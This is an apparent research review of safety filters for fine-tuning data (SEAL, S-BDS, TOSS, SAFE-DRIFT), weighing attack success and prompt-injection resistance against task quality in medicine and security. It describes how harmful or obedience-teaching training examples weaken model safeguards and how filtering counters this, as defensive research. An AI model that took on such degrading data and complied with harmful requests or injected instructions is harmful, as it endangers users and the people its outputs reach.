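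The reversal is much clearer. When the gradient filter removed 40% of the data instead of 20%, attack success rose by 8.7 points, with a standard error of 0.7, which cancelled the whole gain. The judge's results began to worsen at a lower removal rate, and its rise of 8 points between 10% and 40% is 2.7 times the standard error. Reddy and colleagues conclude that gradient filtering can remove about twice as much data as the judge before it stops helping. That ratio is very rough because they tested so few rates, and the gradient filter's best rate could be 15% or 30%.

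The sweep includes no task scores or over-refusal results. A developer doesn't need them at 40% removal, at least for this model and this attack, because the model is no safer than with no filter. They matter at lower rates, because removing 10% of the examples produced 4.3 of the 7.7 points gained by removing 20%. Whether the remaining gain justifies deleting another 94,000 examples depends on what the model would learn from those examples.

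### Why would safety get worse?

Reddy and colleagues suggest that a filter eventually runs out of examples that degrade safety and starts deleting harmless-looking ones that support it. Refusals are the obvious candidates. At the 20% removal rate, SimpleLoRIF deleted about 40% of Tulu 3's two safety-training sets, and the 40% rate removes all of those examples too.

Having less data may also raise the attack success rate. Beyond the first 5% or so, the examples the judge removed were probably almost all chosen at random. Random deletion shrinks the dataset without changing its mix, yet the attack success rate still rose from 36.3% when the judge removed 5% of the data to 43% when it removed 40%. The rate also rose from 38% to 40% when a random 20% was deleted, although that could be noise.

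A smaller random sample of Tulu 3 contains fewer refusals, so a model that learns some of its caution from this data would learn less caution. Training length could also matter. If all the runs used the same number of steps, the model saw each remaining example two-thirds more often after a 40% cut.

If the smaller dataset explains the judge's four-point rise between 20% and 40%, it could explain nearly half of the gradient filter's 8.7-point rise. The rest would have to come from which examples SimpleLoRIF removed, as Reddy and colleagues suggest. Two experiments would help settle this. The first is a control that removes 40% of the examples at random, which the sweep lacks. The second is to put the deleted refusals back into the dataset with 40% removed, take out the same number of other examples at random, and train again.

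### When a fifth isn't enough

In other experiments, a 20% cut left the models far less safe than they were before fine-tuning, which makes a larger cut look attractive. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, then on the 8,000 left after DataShield's cut. In separate experiments, they trained on only 1,000 examples, either chosen at random or ranked by DataShield as least risky. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4, in per cent.

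| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | All 10,000 | 8,000 after DataShield | 1,000 random | 1,000 lowest-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00 | 80.50 | 47.00 | 21.50 | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00 | 61.75 | 32.50 | 26.25 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75 | 79.00 | 60.00 | 37.00 | 2.00 |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75 | 23.75 | 14.25 | 36.75 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50 | 78.50 | 51.25 | 26.75 | 10.20 |
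| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50 | 61.75 | 26.75 | 26.25 | 0.00 |

The same 20% cut undid 86% of the damage for Llama 3 on Alpaca but only 29% for the same model on Dolly. For Llama 3.1 on Dolly, it lowered attack success from 80.5% to 47%, about halfway back to the original 11%. That is a drop of about 1.7 points for each 1% of the data removed. At that rate, the developer would have to remove more than 40% of the dataset in total to get back to 11%. The actual figure is probably higher, because further cuts should help less as the riskier examples run out.

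How much filtering seems to be enough also depends on the test. On HEx-PHI, Llama 3.1 complied with 7.9% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 59.7% after fine-tuning without filtering, and 17.9% after fine-tuning with 20% of the examples removed. A developer who looked only at that test might think removing 20% was nearly enough.

The Qwen results on Dolly may be unreliable. The rows for the unfiltered model and the GradSafe filter exactly match two of Llama 3's rows on all three safety tests, which looks like a copying error.

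The best argument for removing much more data comes from the results of training on only the lowest-risk examples. Keeping 1,000 examples removes about 93% of Dolly, which has about 15,000, and about 98% of Alpaca. After this training, five of the six models complied with fewer harmful requests than before fine-tuning, and Qwen trained on Dolly was almost unchanged.

Much of this safety may come from training less. For Llama 3.1 on Dolly, cutting the data from 10,000 examples to a random 1,000 lowered attack success by 59 points, and choosing the lowest-risk 1,000 instead lowered it by another 18. The smaller set also gave the model about a tenth as many training steps. Llama 3 on Alpaca is an exception, since 1,000 random examples damaged safety more than 10,000 did.

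Training on less data therefore usually made models safer with Alpaca and Dolly, but may have made them less safe with Tulu 3. A likely reason is that Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary instruction data, so the models' caution came almost entirely from earlier training, and each further step of fine-tuning could weaken it. Tulu 3 contains its own safety examples, and a large cut removes some of those too. A developer can't assume that the best removal rate for one kind of dataset will work for the other.

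Zhang and colleagues give no task scores for the 1,000-example models, so their usefulness is unknown, though there is some reason to doubt it. On harmful prompts, the models' predictions stayed close to the original model's, and examples that change a model so little may not teach it much. Dolly's lowest-risk examples also have mostly short answers, which can't show a model how to write a long explanation. The closest evidence is He and colleagues' small GSM8K experiment, in which training on the lowest-scoring problems improved accuracy less than training on random ones.

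The unusually low attack success rates may also come with a loss of usefulness. A model whose compliance with harmful requests fell from 11% to less than 4% could be refusing more harmless requests too. Or it may have learned to give very short answers, which rarely contain enough detail for a classifier to mark as harmful. Tests of over-refusal and answer quality would distinguish these cases from a real improvement.

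### Task quality at several rates

Shen and colleagues measured both safety and task quality at several removal rates. They filtered their seeded SlimOrca mixture with SEAL, then fine-tuned Merlinite 7B on the remaining examples. They report that safety stayed close to that of the original model at removal rates from 20% to 80%. Answers to the task questions got worse as they removed more data, but at 80% the answers were still better than those from the original model or from one trained on all the data.

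The exact figures below are for the two ends of this range. Each is the gain in win rate, in percentage points, over a model trained on the full dataset. Phi-3 and Pythia are the smaller models that learned the SEAL weights.

| Method | Task gain, 20% removed | Task gain, 80% removed | Safety gain, 20% removed | Safety gain, 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, weights from Phi-3 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 19.1 | 14.2 |
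| SEAL, weights from Pythia | 4.8 | 4.7 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| Random deletion | 5.0 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 15.2 |

Removing another 60% of the data lowered the task gain by 2.5 points with the Phi-3 weights, 2.1 with random deletion and 0.1 with the Pythia weights. These losses are small for so much data, and all of them could be noise.

The safety results give no reason to cut more with SEAL. Both SEAL versions were slightly less safe after removing 80% of the data than after removing 20%, although Shen and colleagues expect a larger cut to catch more of the harmful examples. Random deletion became ten points safer over the same range and ended up level with SEAL. With so little data left, the filter's choice of examples no longer made a difference to safety. SEAL kept an advantage only in the task scores, of at most 1.8 points.

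Larger cuts also save computing time. Fine-tuning took 16 hours on the full dataset, 13 after a 20% cut and 3 after an 80% cut. Learning the weights with Pythia added 14 hours, so SEAL with an 80% cut took about as long in total as ordinary fine-tuning. Later runs on the same data could reuse the weights.

These results are a poor guide to harmless specialised data because the mixture was seeded with unsafe exchanges and was also large. An 80% cut left about 22,000 examples, more than twice as many as Li and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues started with. The same cut to a set of 10,000 medical answers would leave 2,000, possibly with none about the rarer conditions. Xiao and colleagues raise the related concern that when SEAL discards a question-and-answer pair because of a bad answer, it also discards the question, so the dataset covers a narrower range of requests.

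Little research has measured how task loss changes with the removal rate for harmless data. The SEAL experiment appears to be the only one on these filters that compares task quality at widely different rates. Li and colleagues measured task scores after removing 20% of the data, and Shi and colleagues removed 5,000 of 25,000 medical examples with every selection method in their main comparison. Xiao and colleagues vary the share of questions whose answers the model rewrites between 5% and 20%, but this is not a removal rate.

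Reddy and colleagues could fill in part of the curve without new training if they kept the 18 models they trained for their sweep, at removal rates of 5%, 10% and 40%. They would need to run the six accuracy tests and ORBench on those models. Adding random-removal controls at the same three rates would take nine more training runs, and would show how much of any loss came from which examples the filter removed rather than how many.

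## Is the safety worth the loss in medicine and other expert fields?

In the most detailed medical study of a safety filter, filtering made two models both safer and better at answering health questions. That result was likely with this dataset, because many of its unsafe answers were also bad medical advice. In another medical experiment, which trained a model on exam questions, protecting the model's other behaviour removed more than half of the improvement in exam scores. Comparable measurements for law, finance and chemistry are hard to find.

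### A pool with 5,000 planted bad answers

Shi and colleagues started with HealthCareMagic-100k, a set of about 100,000 patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online consultation service. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored every reply for risk to patients on a five-point scale. Only 27.68% of the replies scored 1 or 2, the scores the researchers treated as relatively safe.

Some of the replies missed emergencies. One parent wrote about a ten-year-old on antibiotics whose temperature had fallen to 93.8°F (34.3°C). The reply said that a low temperature was generally harmless and suggested cleaning the ear with buds. A student with a stiff jaw, fever and shortness of breath got a schedule for tetanus vaccinations and no advice to go to hospital.

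GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote 45,000 replies, with instructions to keep accurate and useful information, correct unsafe claims, avoid firm diagnoses and individual prescriptions, and recommend professional or emergency care where appropriate. The student's new reply says that a clogged toilet alone doesn't establish exposure to tetanus, but that the symptoms need emergency assessment now, whatever the cause.

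Five clinicians reviewed 25,000 of the rewritten replies in three rounds and sent any that failed back for another revision. These became the safe reference answers. The filters had to clean a separate pool of 25,000 replies: 20,000 rewritten ones that no clinician had checked and 5,000 originals with risk scores of 4 or 5. Each filter kept 80% of the pool, without access to the risk scores.

Shi and colleagues compared four filters: DSIR, LESS, SEAL, and S-BDS (Scalable Bilevel Data Selection), their own variant of SEAL. DSIR keeps the examples whose wording most resembles the reference answers, and LESS keeps those with the most similar gradients.

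S-BDS addresses a weakness in how SEAL ranks examples. On a general instruction dataset, SEAL gave 5% of the examples 42% of the total weight. Most of the other weights are then close to zero, and their order, which decides what the filter deletes, becomes unreliable. With $p_i$ for example $i$'s share of the total weight, S-BDS adds a penalty to the quantity that SEAL minimises:

$$c\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

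The penalty is lowest when every example has the same share of the weight, and $c$ sets its strength. On the same dataset, the penalty cut the share held by the top 5% of examples from 42% to 13%.

### Safer and better answers

The table gives each model's Health Score (its percentage score on HealthBench) and its safe rate (the share of its PatientSafetyBench answers that counted as safe).

| Training data | Health Score: Llama 3.1 8B | Health Score: Qwen3 8B | Safe rate: Llama 3.1 8B | Safe rate: Qwen3 8B |
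|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 15.10 | 30.78 | 57.30 | 79.83 |
| Random deletion | 14.58 | 31.23 | 62.88 | 81.76 |
| DSIR | 16.99 | 32.42 | 62.66 | 81.33 |
| LESS | 16.45 | 31.34 | 63.09 | 81.97 |
| SEAL | 18.85 | 31.32 | 64.67 | 82.62 |
| S-BDS | 19.04 | 31.78 | 69.31 | 85.62 |

Both models had higher Health Scores after every filter than after random deletion or training on the whole pool. Compared with training on the whole pool, S-BDS raised Llama's Health Score by 3.9 points and its safe rate by 12 points. It raised Qwen's Health Score by 1 point and its safe rate by 5.8 points.

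Which examples the filter removes explains only part of the safety gain. Random deletion leaves about the same share of planted answers in the data, yet it raised Llama's safe rate by 5.6 points and Qwen's by 1.9. That increase may come from training for a fifth fewer steps, or it may be chance. S-BDS beat random deletion by 6.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Qwen (30 and 18 of the test's 466 questions). DSIR and LESS were within half a point of random deletion on safety.

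Llama's gain in Health Score is easier to attribute to the filter, because random deletion lowered the score by half a point and S-BDS scored 4.5 points higher than random deletion.

Shi and colleagues used a single random seed, so nobody knows how much these scores would vary between training runs. Clinicians also disagreed with the automatic safety ratings on 15% of 40 sampled answers from the Qwen model trained with S-BDS and 17.5% of 40 from the one trained on the whole pool. Both disagreement rates are well above Qwen's 5.8-point gain, though errors in the two sets of ratings may partly cancel out.

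Most of the models' answers were rated 2, for limited information with suitable caution, and relatively few were rated 1, for a refusal, so refusals alone don't explain why the models became safer. But the safe rate covers only careless or harmful medical advice. A model could do well on it and still help someone build a weapon, so these results can't be compared with the attack success rates in other filter studies.

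The choice of model mattered more than the choice of filter. Qwen trained on the unfiltered pool was safer than Llama trained with any filter, and its Health Score was more than 11 points higher than Llama's best. Shi and colleagues don't report how either model scored before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether a developer would have done better to skip fine-tuning.

### Why this was a favourable case

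A reply that misses an emergency is unsafe and wrong, so deleting it protects patients and removes a bad training example. Many of the original replies were also badly written or garbled, and a model gains nothing from learning to write like that. One recommended an antibiotic called "Augmenting", apparently a corruption of Augmentin, and another had the words "Chat Doctor" in the middle of a sentence about muscle spasms.

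The removal rate also matched the share of planted answers, at 20%, so a perfect filter would have deleted all 5,000 of them and nothing else. If only 2% of the pool had been bad, the same cut would have deleted at least 4,500 acceptable answers. Shi and colleagues don't report how many of the planted answers each filter caught.

A developer who starts with the original dataset has the opposite problem. About 72% of the replies in that dataset scored 3 or worse. Even if a filter removed 20% of the data and took only replies from that group, about 65% of the remaining replies would still score 3 or worse.

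The planted answers may also have been easy for a filter to recognise by their writing style, because GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the rest of the pool and the reference answers. Like the low-memory version of SEAL, S-BDS lowers the weight of examples that the model fits badly, and here those were probably the garbled forum replies. Style can't be the whole explanation, though, because DSIR compares wording directly and made the models no safer than random deletion did.

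The rewriting instructions drew on the same five risk categories as PatientSafetyBench, so the reference answers were close to answers that score well on the test. The safe rate therefore probably overstates how much safer the models would be by other standards.

### Giving the safer data more weight

Shi and colleagues also ran an experiment in which improving safety did lower quality somewhat. They combined the 25,000 reviewed answers with the 20,000 that S-BDS had kept, and called this the safety-oriented data. They mixed it with the remaining 50,000 HealthCareMagic replies, which they hadn't screened, at several weights. The weight was the probability that each training example came from the safety-oriented data. The number of training steps was the same at every weight.

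| Weight of safety-oriented data | Health Score: Llama 3.1 8B | Health Score: Qwen3 8B | Safe rate: Llama 3.1 8B | Safe rate: Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.94 | 33.46 | 37.98 | 69.74 |
| 0.25 | 20.51 | 33.89 | 42.71 | 71.89 |
| 0.5 | 21.28 | 34.20 | 55.58 | 78.54 |
| 0.75 | 20.10 | 33.19 | 64.16 | 82.62 |
| 1 | 19.80 | 33.02 | 74.68 | 86.27 |

Both models became safer and answered better as the weight increased to 0.5. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 increased Llama's safe rate by another 19.10 points but lowered its Health Score by 1.48 points. Qwen's safe rate rose by 7.73 points, while its Health Score fell by 1.18. The full weight therefore suits a developer who would accept a loss of at least 0.08 points of Health Score for each point of safe rate gained with Llama, or 0.15 with Qwen.

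Most of that loss in quality came between 0.5 and 0.75. Going from 0.75 to 1 lowered quality by only 0.30 points for Llama and 0.17 for Qwen, and it produced about half of the safety gain. Compared with using only the unscreened replies, using only the safety-oriented data lowered quality by 0.14 points for Llama and 0.44 for Qwen, and raised their safe rates by 37 and 17 points.

These differences in Health Score are small and also come from one seed, so the peak at 0.5 could be partly luck. But both models peaked there, which is some evidence that it's real.

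At a weight of 1, the model is trained on none of the 50,000 unscreened replies and on more of the safety-oriented ones instead. A filter deletes examples without replacing them, so the weight isn't equivalent to a removal rate. The experiment measures the performance lost by replacing careless answers with careful ones, which may be much smaller than the loss from removing answers altogether.

### When the training material is sound

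Exam questions are a harder test for a filter because their answers are meant to teach correct medicine, so it has few bad ones to delete. In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) selected 500 of 2,000 multiple-choice questions from the medical question set MedMCQA and used them to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model.

SAFE-DRIFT differs from the filters in the other studies because its score includes usefulness to the task. It looks for the change in the model's weights, $\Delta\theta$, that most improves the target skill while keeping the change in other behaviour within a budget $b$:

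$$\max_{\Delta\theta}\ -g\cdot\Delta\theta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta\le b$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on a few examples of the target task. The matrix $F$ measures how much a change in each direction would alter the model's answers to a set of reference prompts. A further constraint limits the size of the change. SAFE-DRIFT then picks the training examples whose combined effect comes closest to the ideal change.

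In the medical experiment, the target was MedQA and the reference prompts came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Training on 500 random questions raised MedQA accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered the TruthfulQA score by 6.9. Training on 500 questions chosen by SAFE-DRIFT raised accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered the TruthfulQA score by 3.8. Using SAFE-DRIFT therefore reduced the loss in truthfulness by 45% and the gain in medical accuracy by 55%.

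Jung and colleagues averaged results over three runs. The loss in MedQA accuracy is about four standard errors and the truthfulness preserved is about two standard errors, so the evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. On BBQ, the runs varied too much to show a difference.

The loss in medical performance was large because most of the useful questions also affected the behaviour that the method was meant to protect. By Jung and colleagues' measure, 77% of the candidate questions improved medical skill partly through weight changes that the reference answers were sensitive to. The share was 31% for a set of programming examples, with stereotype bias as the behaviour to protect. Training on the programming examples that SAFE-DRIFT selected raised the HumanEval score by 13.2 points, compared with 13.6 for random selection.

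This is evidence that selecting data for safety can reduce a model's expertise, but it is only indirect evidence about safety filters. Jung and colleagues measured truthfulness and bias instead of refusals, and they deleted 75% of the data. When Li and colleagues deleted 20% of a biomedical dataset, accuracy hardly changed.

### Weighing the harm against the quality

A developer should filter if the harm avoided is worth more than the task quality lost. Over a month, say, the condition is

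$$R\,\Delta p\,u\,H\;>\;N\,\Delta e\,v\,E$$

On the left, $R$ is the number of requests that could lead to harm, $\Delta p$ is the drop in the share of them that get an unsafe answer, $u$ is the share of those unsafe answers that other safeguards would have missed, and $H$ is the average harm from one that gets through. On the right, $N$ is the number of all requests, $\Delta e$ is the rise in the share that get a poor answer, $v$ is the share of those poor answers that nobody corrects, and $E$ is the average harm from an uncorrected one. If filtering improves the answers, as S-BDS did, the right side is negative and there is no tradeoff.

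The example below compares a public chatbot for patients with a tool that hospital staff must log in to use. The numbers are invented, though the six-point drop in unsafe answers is close to S-BDS's lead over random deletion for Llama. In both columns, filtering is assumed to lower quality somewhat.

| | Patient chatbot | Clinicians' tool |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a month | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Requests that could lead to harm | 2,000 | 200 |
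| Unsafe answers avoided, at 6 points | 120 | 12 |
| Share that other safeguards would have missed | 50% | 10% |
| Harmful answers avoided | 60 | 1.2 |
| Extra poor answers | 200 (0.2%) | 500 (0.5%) |
| Share that nobody corrects | 100% | 10% |
| Uncorrected poor answers | 200 | 50 |
| Break-even value of $H/E$ | 3.3 | 42 |

For the chatbot, filtering is worth it if one harmful answer is at least 3.3 times as bad as one ordinary poor answer. That seems likely when a harmful answer can lead to a missed emergency and most poor answers are just vague. For the clinicians' tool, a harmful answer would have to be about 42 times as bad. Clinicians catch most mistakes of both kinds, but the filter prevents few harmful answers and causes many more poor ones.

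The clinicians' tool loses more quality in this example because patient-safety criteria count some answers that clinicians need as unsafe. Shi and colleagues' criteria treat giving a personalised dose or prescribing a specific medicine as the unlicensed practice of medicine. This makes sense for a worried patient who has described two symptoms, but a hospital doctor may need that dose, and a model trained mostly on answers that recommend seeing a doctor could be useless to her.

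There are still good arguments for filtering the clinicians' tool. Staff share passwords, and a hospital may later put the same model behind a patient website. If someone copies the model's weights, they can bypass the login, but any safety trained into the weights is copied too. If a harmful answer could kill someone while most poor answers waste a minute, $H/E$ could easily exceed 42.

Filtering the chatbot isn't automatically right either. A patient with chest pain who gets an evasive answer may wait too long to call an ambulance. If one in 20 of the 200 extra poor answers did as much harm as an unsafe one, they would offset 10 of the 60 harmful answers avoided. At three in ten, they would offset all 60. Developers therefore have to include the harm from a weaker model in $E$.

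Other safeguards also lower the value of filtering. A second model could check each answer before the patient sees it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes another option, which is to repair the model after training. If such measures stopped 95% of the chatbot's unsafe answers instead of half, filtering would prevent six harmful answers a month and the break-even ratio would rise to 33.

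The developer of the clinicians' tool has options besides a patient-safety filter and no filter at all. It could have clinicians write the reference answers for their own use, including doses and diagnoses. For medical assistants, Reddy and colleagues suggest deleting only the examples whose nearest match among the unsafe reference answers is in the category "Endangering Public Health".

### How much safety is at stake?

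Applying the rule requires an estimate of how many unsafe answers filtering would prevent, which depends on how much fine-tuning weakens safety. Several recent studies found that medical fine-tuning does weaken it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compares medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from, using Japanese conversations in which the user presses for unethical help over several turns. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter model. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure, including how it handled contradictions.

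But the same medical model can look safer or less safe than the model it was built from, depending on the test. On the high-risk medical questions in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the rate of unsafe answers rose by 59.6 points for UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1, and fell by 35.8 points for Aloe-Beta, another Llama-based model, whose training data included safety examples. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), where the models control a robot that looks after patients, UltraMedical was safer than its original model and Aloe was less safe.

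Aloe-Beta's improvement may also have more to do with its starting point than with its safety examples. The comparison is with the base version of Llama 3.1, which had probably not been through Meta's safety training and had little safety to lose, since it gave unsafe answers 59.7% of the time. A developer will get the most useful estimate of $\Delta p$ by testing its own model on the requests its users are likely to make.

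### Computer security

Security is the only other expert field here with detailed measurements, but they cover fine-tuning and rewriting, not filtering. A useful security dataset has to describe attacks. CyberLLMInstruct has 54,928 instructions and answers, of which 35% concern malware and 25% concern phishing and other ways of deceiving people. The answers describe the steps of an attack and give outline code, but no working malware. If a filter deleted the riskiest fifth, the rest would still be about attacks.

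*CyberLLMInstruct* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that fine-tuned models scored up to 92.50% on CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge. But Llama 3.1 8B became much worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. Its score for resisting these attacks fell from 0.95 to 0.15 after fine-tuning.

In *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data*, ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) confirmed the damage with a different set of tests. They then had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite every example to warn about misuse, state legal limits and explain how the information helps defenders. The table gives the share of prompt-injection tests each model failed.

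| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original data | Rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 9.1% | 68.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.8% | 71.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 9.5% | 72.0% | 4.2% |

ElZemity and colleagues say that rewriting keeps the technical content useful, but the failure rates don't measure usefulness. A model that answered every security question with a warning might also resist these attacks. The experiment does show that training on security doesn't have to make a model easier to attack.

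Many security tools read emails and files written by attackers, so resisting prompt injection is part of their task. A tool that follows an instruction hidden in a suspicious file has failed at that task. For such a tool, some of the safety gain should also count as quality under the rule, much as a missed emergency in medicine counts on both sides. A tool that teaches students how attacks work would benefit less from this resistance and might lose more from deletions.

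### Law, finance and chemistry

*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites earlier work in which models became less safe after adaptation to biomedicine, finance and law, so the problem that filters address probably exists in all three fields. But no known study compares filtered and unfiltered models on legal, financial or chemical tasks, so two of the rule's terms, $\Delta p$ and $\Delta e$, are unknown for those tasks.

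Medicine's figures are a poor guide to law and finance, where a content judge like Reddy and colleagues' may mark down sound advice because it lacks a disclaimer. How much losing that advice matters depends on who uses the tool. A disclaimer might help a member of the public but would be a nuisance to a solicitor who wants a clause checked.

Chemistry probably has the most extreme values. Few users of a chemistry assistant will ask for help with a weapon, so $R$ is tiny, but one successful answer could do more damage than thousands of failed homework problems. Legitimate work uses much of the same knowledge, so a filter could remove many useful examples for each dangerous one. Access controls may therefore be a better first safeguard, though a developer who plans to release the weights can't rely on them.

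The two medical experiments suggest an inexpensive check for any of these fields. Before training, a developer could ask a lawyer, an accountant or a chemist to read a few hundred of the examples the filter would delete. If many contain bad advice, as in HealthCareMagic, filtering may well improve the model. If most are sound, the developer should expect filtering to reduce task performance and should measure the loss.

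## Can the useful part of a flagged example be kept?

A developer who finds sound teaching material among the flagged examples can keep it by rewriting the unsafe answers, as in the medical and security experiments. Other options are to mask only the riskiest words so the model doesn't learn from them, limit how much of any one skill's data the filter removes, or keep all the task data and add examples of refusals. Masking has given better task scores than deleting whole examples, though mostly on data seeded with harmful answers. Adding refusals has barely changed task scores, but it can backfire if the added examples are poor.

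### Masking the riskiest words

Fine-tuning changes a model's predictions on harmful requests most in the first few words of the answer, so the simplest idea is to skip those words in training. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind LARF, tried this in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* by masking the first five tokens of every answer. The model still reads a masked token, but training no longer rewards it for producing that token. Safety improved, but the answers to task questions got worse.

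Short answers partly explain the loss. One example in the paper is a multiple-choice question about winter driving whose answer starts with "D:". Masking the first five tokens hides the letter, which is most of what the example teaches. A fixed mask also misses damage later in the answer, where the fine-tuned model's predictions at some positions had also shifted away from the original model's and towards those of a deliberately harmful model.

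Li and colleagues therefore propose TOSS, which scores every token separately. It needs two extra models, one fine-tuned on harmful answers and one on good answers to the task. For token $y_j$, which follows prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<j}$, the score is the difference between the two models' losses:

$$S(y_j)=\log p_{\text{harm}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})-\log p_{\text{task}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})$$

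If the harmful model gives a word a probability of 0.2 and the task model gives it 0.05, the word's score is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. A digit in a worked sum might get 0.6 from the harmful model and 0.9 from the task model, for a score of about −0.4. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset together and masks the 10% with the highest scores.

The second term measures usefulness, which most safety filters don't measure. When Li and colleagues scored tokens with the harmful model alone, safety still improved but task answers got much worse. Scoring with the task model alone improved task answers but not safety.

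The main experiment used the seeded SlimOrca mixture from the SEAL study. SEAL deleted 10% of the examples and TOSS masked 10% of the tokens. The table gives win rates against a model trained on all the data, as judged by GPT-4o. The task questions come from SlimOrca and the harmful requests from HEx-PHI.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: task | Llama 3 8B: safety | Llama 2 7B: task | Llama 2 7B: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
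| Random tokens masked | 47.97 | 65.03 | 52.74 | 49.16 |
| Safe examples added, nothing removed | 50.47 | 64.63 | 53.10 | 51.34 |
| SEAL | 57.41 | 68.83 | 52.51 | 50.33 |
| TOSS | 68.37 | 87.54 | 57.29 | 69.90 |

TOSS's task win rate was 11 points higher than SEAL's for Llama 3 and 5 points higher for Llama 2. The comparison is a little unfair to SEAL, because almost 20% of the examples were harmful and removing 10% of the examples could eliminate only about half of those. TOSS could mask part of every harmful example. But TOSS also did better at the other removal rates in the paper.

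Li and colleagues measured accuracy directly in a maths experiment. They mixed 45,000 MetaMath problems with 11,000 harmful exchanges and tested Llama 3 on GSM8K. It scored 58.59% after training on everything, 60.62% with SEAL and 62.97% with TOSS. TOSS's 2.35-point lead over SEAL amounts to 31 of the 1,319 test problems. If two equally good models disagreed on a fifth of the problems, their scores would typically differ by about 1.2 points by chance, so the lead is suggestive but not conclusive.

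The test on harmless data is closer to the problem most developers have. It combined SlimOrca with the harmless-looking examples that He and colleagues identified and 400 examples from Qi and colleagues that present the model as completely obedient. TOSS's task win rate was 60.57%, compared with 52.38% for SEAL. On HEx-PHI the two were nearly equal, at 55.75% and 55.57%, but TOSS led by almost six points on a second safety test made from dialogues. Masking tokens therefore gave better task answers than deleting examples, but its safety advantage was smaller and less consistent.

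The model trained with TOSS also gave better answers than the model trained on all the data. Keeping useful words can't explain this, because the full-data model learned from all of them. TOSS probably works partly as a quality filter, masking words to which the task model assigns low probability. The task model was trained on a sample of OpenOrca, the larger collection behind SlimOrca, so it suited the test questions well. A developer in a specialised field would need a clean sample of its own data to get the same benefit.

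TOSS also leaves a lot of harmful material in the training data, since it masks only some of the words in a bad answer. Llama 3 complied with 54.54% of harmful HEx-PHI requests after TOSS, as measured by a phrase search, compared with 73.93% after SEAL and 86.96% with all the data. Refusals of SlimOrca questions stayed near 1% after TOSS, but few of these ordinary questions look suspicious enough to test over-refusal.

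The method depends heavily on the harmful model. When Li and colleagues trained that model on 500 harmful examples instead of 1,300, Llama 2's safety win rate fell from about 70% to 43.81%, which is worse than with no masking. Its task win rate fell to 50.12%, so TOSS also lost its advantage on the task. A variant called TOSS-Pro fixes this by finding the examples in the dataset with the highest-scoring tokens and training the harmful model further on them. After two rounds, the version that started with 500 examples reached 73.87% for safety and 59.45% for the task. But this dataset contained 22,000 harmful exchanges. If the dataset were harmless, the examples TOSS-Pro selects might teach the harmful model very little about harm.

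TOSS takes more computing time than ordinary fine-tuning because the developer trains two extra models and runs both over the whole dataset. Li and colleagues don't report how many hours this takes, but they show that models with the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can share one set of masks. Masks made with Llama 3 8B gave two smaller Llama models task win rates of 55.34% and 58.78%, compared with 51.66% and 50.83% for SEAL.

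### A limit for each skill

A developer can also keep deleting whole examples but cap the share that the filter removes from each part of the dataset. This protects skills with few examples, which a uniform cut across the dataset might remove entirely. The table shows an invented dataset of 10,000 examples. In the first three rows, the uniform cut removes about the same shares as SimpleLoRIF removed from NuminaMath, the grade-school problems and No Robots. The fourth row is a skill with few examples, nearly all of which get high risk scores.

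| Part | Examples | Deleted by a uniform 20% cut | Deleted with a 25% cap | Deleted with a 25% cap, same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic maths | 4,000 | 320 (8%) | 320 | 500 |
| Word problems | 3,000 | 600 (20%) | 600 | 750 |
| Answers written by people | 2,800 | 896 (32%) | 700 | 700 |
| Recovering from error messages | 200 | 184 (92%) | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,670 | 2,000 |

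The uniform cut leaves 16 examples of recovering from errors, and the cap leaves 150. To keep those extra 134, the developer has to keep 330 examples in total that the filter would have deleted. The developer can either accept a smaller cut of 16.7%, or match the dataset size under the uniform cut by deleting another 330 maths examples, which have lower risk scores than the 330 examples kept.

The tool that Reddy and colleagues released with SafeTulu lets a developer filter only certain parts of Tulu 3 and choose the removal rate. When they removed 20% of the dataset, a cap of 25% per part would have affected five of the 15 parts in their breakdown: No Robots, the OpenAssistant group, the prompts about the model's identity and the two safety-training sets. Capping removal from the safety-training sets might make the model safer, because the filter was deleting refusals.

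Limiting the share of each data source that a filter can remove can still fail to protect a skill. SimpleLoRIF removed so little of NuminaMath that a 25% cap would restore none of the deleted examples with Python errors. To protect error recovery, a developer would first have to label the examples by skill.

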